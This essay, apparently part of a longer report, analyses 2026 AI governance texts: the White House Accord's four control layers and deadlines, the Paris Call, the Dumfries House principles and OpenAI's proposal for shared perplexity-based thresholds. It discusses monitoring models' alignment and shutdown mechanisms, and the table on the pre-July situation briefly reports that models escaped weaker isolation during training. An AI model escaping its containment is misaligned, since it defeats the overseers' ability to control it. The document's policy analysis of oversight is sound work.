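On 29 September the leaders of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump. They were Sundar Pichai of Google, Amodei of Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Musk of xAI and Jensen Huang of Nvidia. Microsoft and Amazon, which both have frameworks, did not sign. "Super intelligence" is Trump's new name for AI in general, so the title does not limit the Accord to machines that outperform people.

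The Accord has four layers of control, which The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) quotes at length.

| Layer | What the company should do | What the Accord leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Internal controls | Monitor models' capabilities and alignment, and prevent them from hacking other systems | Which results require action |
| Internal team | Check that the controls work and fix any problems | How independent the team must be |
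| External auditor or evaluator | Assess whether the controls work as intended | Who qualifies and which tests to use |
| Independent board committee | Receive reports and make sure the company fixes problems | Whether the committee can block a release |

The Accord contains no capability threshold and no definition of severe harm. Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out that it also does not create a common auditor or specify a testing method. These gaps make the external audits a weaker source of convergence. Suppose Alder, one of the invented developers from the first section, designs its classifiers to stop 99% of dangerous requests, and Birch designs its own to stop 80%. If both sets work as designed, both companies pass an audit of whether their controls work "as intended", even though Birch lets through twenty times the share of dangerous requests that Alder does.

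The Accord affects which dangers companies watch for. It names cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats, so Anthropic has promised the White House that it will monitor a danger it removed from its main policy in February. Automated AI research is not on the list, although it was the subject of the employees' letter.

AI Central, an opinion blog, counts 308 words in the Accord and complains that it uses "should" throughout and has no deadlines or penalties. The blog's claim that every signatory already had all four layers goes beyond the public evidence. The 2025 scoring review found that most of the six had promised little about board committees and that none had guaranteed outside evaluators' independence. Some may have had arrangements that their frameworks did not mention, but the Accord asks for more than most had committed to in writing.

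Some deadlines followed on 3 December, after officials met the companies again. CNA (2026) and Sputnik quote them from a White House statement:

| Date | What the companies agreed to do |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Form an internal team and hire an external auditor |
| 31 December 2026 | Announce a roadmap and timeline for controls that monitor alignment |
| 31 January 2027 | Have "minimum internal standards" for internal controls |
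| 31 January 2027 | "Aim" to have a board committee meet to review compliance |

The phrase "minimum internal standards" could mean one minimum for all six companies or a separate minimum that each company writes for itself. Only a shared minimum would give the companies a common baseline, and it would cover controls, not the capability level at which controls become necessary. The companies are to hire their auditors a month before the minimum standards are due, so an auditor who starts in December will at first have little to measure a company against except the company's own plans.

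### The Paris and Dumfries House texts

French president Emmanuel Macron brought governments and seven companies together on 9 November. They issued the Paris Call for AI safety (ABC Color, *Macron reúne a gobiernos y empresas tecnológicas para impulsar la seguridad*, 2026). Governments, developers and researchers promised to establish a common framework for evaluating and managing the risks of advanced models, to publish the non-sensitive results in standard formats, and to collect them in a public repository. Developers agreed to disclose known risks, let qualified independent experts evaluate their models, and have ways of shutting the models down.

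Libnanews (2026) lists Anthropic, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI among the seven signatories. The declaration appears to be the November one mentioned earlier, which has ten signatories. It stayed open to new signatories, which would explain the larger number.

Among the government-backed texts, the Paris Call comes closest to addressing the measurement problem found throughout the frameworks. If Anthropic and OpenAI both reported how often their models completed the same simulated attack, over how many attempts and with what token limit, outsiders could compare the results without relying on either company's verdict. This would help most with cyber risks and much less with biological ones, because companies would treat many of the useful biology results as sensitive. The Call's evaluations are also meant to cover nuclear and radiological risks, which neither Anthropic's nor OpenAI's main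 framework now includes.

The French government announced neither a timetable nor penalties for companies that break their promises. Japan's prime minister, Sanae Takaichi, stressed that states could take different approaches to monitoring models, so governments may not want a single method.

The Dumfries House principles of 4 December are much more general. They grew out of a September meeting that King Charles held with AI leaders in Scotland, followed by confidential discussions run by the British Ditchley Foundation. Executives from Google DeepMind, Nvidia, OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Amazon attended the launch, according to The National. WSOC-TV's *King Charles III and tech leaders unveil principles* reports ten principles, including that AI must be "safe, honest and transparent by design" and that people must always control it.

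The principles are not meant to prescribe a regulatory system (IT-Online, *AI leaders get behind AI principles*, 2026). At the launch, John Lazar, president of the Royal Academy of Engineering, said that engineers still had to turn them into responsible practice, including by testing and monitoring systems and deciding who is accountable at each stage. A developer with strict thresholds and one with none could both endorse the principles without changing anything.

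### A proposal for shared thresholds

In late November, OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* called for capability thresholds shared by the whole industry. Developers would have to show that they had sufficient safeguards before their models passed each threshold. The proposal followed a 22 November essay in which Pachocki called for shared measures of progress, according to People Matters' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control*. Amodei had presented his own proposals for laws on the pace of development a few hours before OpenAI's post.

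OpenAI would base the thresholds on perplexity, used alongside other evaluations. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts the next piece of a text, and lower scores mean better predictions. A model with a perplexity of 8 is about as uncertain as if it were choosing among eight equally likely options at each prediction. OpenAI published its own models' perplexity over time as a first step, but outsiders cannot verify the figures because they come from internal code.

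Pachocki acknowledges that perplexity is hard to compare between companies. One reason is that models divide text into tokens differently. Suppose two models each give the same passage a probability of 1 in 2³⁰⁰⁰. If one divides it into 1,000 tokens, its perplexity is 2^(3000/1000), or 8. If the other divides it into 1,500 tokens, its perplexity is 2^(3000/1500), or 4. The second model looks much better, although both predict the passage equally well. Companies could fix this by agreeing to calculate perplexity per character on the same passages.

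Pachocki also concedes that perplexity does not capture improvements from step-by-step reasoning, a weakness that is harder to fix. It does not measure danger either. If a developer removed most of the dangerous biology from its training data, its model would be much less useful to someone making a weapon, but could still predict ordinary text as well as a model trained on that material. Perplexity might therefore signal that a model needs closer examination, much as computing power does in the laws, but it could not replace the existing thresholds for biology or cyber.

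OpenAI set no perplexity value for the first threshold, but suggested that the criteria for passing it should focus on whether developers can still monitor what their models are doing. In the same post, OpenAI admitted that it increasingly makes major safety decisions "without knowing whether other labs are operating according to comparable standards". It wrote this more than a year after agreeing, through the Frontier Model Forum, to exchange information about dangerous capabilities.

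Few of the year's public texts deal with thresholds at all:

| Text | Definitions | Thresholds | Procedure |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Pacing the Frontier" letter | None | None | Tools for controlling the pace of AI research |
| Amodei's essay, 12 September | None among its three proposals | None among its three proposals | Embedded evaluators and coordination |
| White House Accord, 29 September | Names dangers, does not define severe harm | None | Four layers of control |
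| Paris Call, 9 November | Names dangers | None, but promises a common evaluation framework | Standard reporting and outside evaluation |
| OpenAI's proposal, late November | Suggests a measure of general capability | Proposes shared ones, without values | Proof of safeguards before going further |
| Accord milestones, 3 December | None | None | Dates for auditors and minimum controls |
| Dumfries House principles, 4 December | Broad values | None | Shared responsibility in general terms |

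### Pressure in the other direction

Developers also had reasons to resist tighter or more uniform standards. OpenAI said its September pause had a "real competitive cost". According to Engadget, Altman had asked employees to focus on the core ChatGPT business, and OpenAI then presented the reported changes to its preparedness team as streamlining ahead of a public share sale.

On his first day back in office in January 2025, Trump revoked his predecessor's executive order on AI. On 2 June 2026 he signed an order creating a voluntary government review of advanced models before release, which PPC Land's *Trump signs AI order reviving the safety review he abolished* (2026) describes as a full circle. By the end of September he had apparently turned back towards lighter regulation, according to the law firm Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026). It notes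 that he called the Accord, a voluntary agreement with AI leaders, "self-policing". Scribner, Mills and Curi's *Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards* (2026) reports that he also called it "morally binding" and predicted that the companies would police each other.

That prediction is optimistic. A company can police a rival only if it can see what the rival is doing, and OpenAI says it cannot see what its rivals are doing. Trump has also argued that the United States must not let China take the lead, which gives any developer an argument against slowing down.

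Meta and Nvidia reportedly opposed the proposed Standards Authority and its public-private predecessor, but both signed the Accord. Zuckerberg called it "a significant positive step". Their position is consistent if they object to rules written by competitors, since the Accord lets each company choose its own auditor and design its own controls. As a result, the texts with the widest support require the least uniformity.

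AI Central accuses the leading companies of seeking rules that suit them. It cites the Accord's statement that the measures might eventually make sense as law. If Congress passed them in that form, the signatories would already comply, while smaller companies and developers of open-weight models would have to build audit teams and board committees from scratch. Andrew Ferguson of the Federal Trade Commission has similarly complained about a "moat".

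OpenAI's November post partly answers the suspicion that the companies wanted to burden their rivals. The company wrote that it wants many companies to succeed, that standards must accommodate different technical approaches, and that without shared standards the more cautious developers lose ground. This argument has some merit, since OpenAI and Anthropic have both accepted delays they could have avoided. AI Central itself observes that the Accord asks for less than the companies had publicly demanded, which is odd if they wanted to burden their rivals.

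Still, a rule can favour large companies even if they proposed it in good faith, and the Accord is more open to this criticism than a shared capability threshold would be. If Congress required every developer to have a board committee and an external auditor, a start-up with twenty employees would have to pay for both, however weak its model. A capability threshold would impose no requirements on the same start-up until its model became dangerous. The companies could therefore answer their critics better by agreeing on thresholds than by defending the Accord.

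### Whether pressure brought standards together

Pressure might lead developers with weaker safety standards to match those with stronger ones. It might also lead companies to settle on what they all already do, or to agree on wording while their practices still differ. A joint press release would look much the same in each case, so it helps to check which policies and practices were in place before the incidents.

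| Development in the second half of 2026 | What existed before the July disclosures |
|---|---|
| External audits in the Accord | External security testing in the White House commitments of 2023; third-party audits in a federal blueprint by June 2026 |
| Government and companies agreeing on voluntary checks | The June order on reviews before release |
| Plans for a standards body | Demis Hassabis's proposal of 14 July |
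| Safety cases at OpenAI | Safety cases in Google DeepMind's framework |
| Restrictions on internet access during training at OpenAI | Weaker isolation, which models escaped |

OpenAI hosts the federal blueprint on its own website. In June, the Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) criticised the blueprint because its most important requirements, including third-party audits, depended on steps that the blueprint did not set out. OpenAI was therefore circulating the idea of such audits before its models entered Hugging Face, so the idea cannot have come from the incidents. The incidents may have made it easier to persuade the leaders of six companies to sign.

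The evidence that pressure raised standards is strongest for OpenAI, which expanded its monitoring at considerable expense, cut frontier training off from the live internet and promised to match Anthropic on embedded evaluators. Anthropic had loosened its commitments in its February revision, and several other developers had weakened theirs, so the tightening after July was a change of direction. But OpenAI already had the second-highest score in the 2025 review, and there is no comparable evidence yet for xAI or Nvidia, which had more room to improve. Their first real test is the Accord's deadlines, and outsiders can judge the result only if the companies disclose their auditors' identities and findings.

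The Accord mostly fits the second possibility, that companies settle on what they already do or have already promised. In 2023 the Biden administration obtained voluntary commitments that included internal and external security testing. FedScoop's *Where Biden's voluntary AI commitments go from here* lists five of the Accord's six signatories, all except xAI, as participants. Three years later, the same five promised internal controls and external evaluation again. The board committee and the December deadlines are more substantial additions.

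Agreement is easiest to find in wording. The employees' letter brought together people who disagreed about whether pacing would help, and the Dumfries House principles commit nobody to a particular action. On 29 October, OpenAI reorganised its Model Spec, the public document on how its models should behave, around five values, including honesty and minimising harm. CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines* likens the change to Anthropic's written constitution for Claude. The two companies' descriptions of good behaviour may well have become more alike, but neither document specifies when a model is too dangerous to release. OpenAI also admitted that its current models do not yet fully reflect the new text.

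Even where a change followed an incident, other causes are hard to exclude. The European Commission gained its enforcement powers on 2 August 2026. On 7 August OpenAI announced that Astra might have reached Critical, and on 18 August it announced the rewrite of its framework. New legal duties, a more capable model and a public embarrassment all came within about a month, and each could have prompted the rewrite. In its account, OpenAI mentions its models' growing capability and the breach, but a company has reasons to present its decisions as foresight rather than a reaction to criticism. FedScoop similarly noted that it was unclear whether companies acted because of the 2023 commitments or would have acted anyway.

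The effect of pressure is hard to isolate because no similar developers escaped it. Three of the Accord's signatories had disclosed incidents and three were not among those Infosecurity Magazine listed, yet all six made the same promises. This suggests that a company did not need an incident of its own to sign. Incidents at other companies may still have had an effect, because a breach at one company can also alarm its rivals, their employees and the president.
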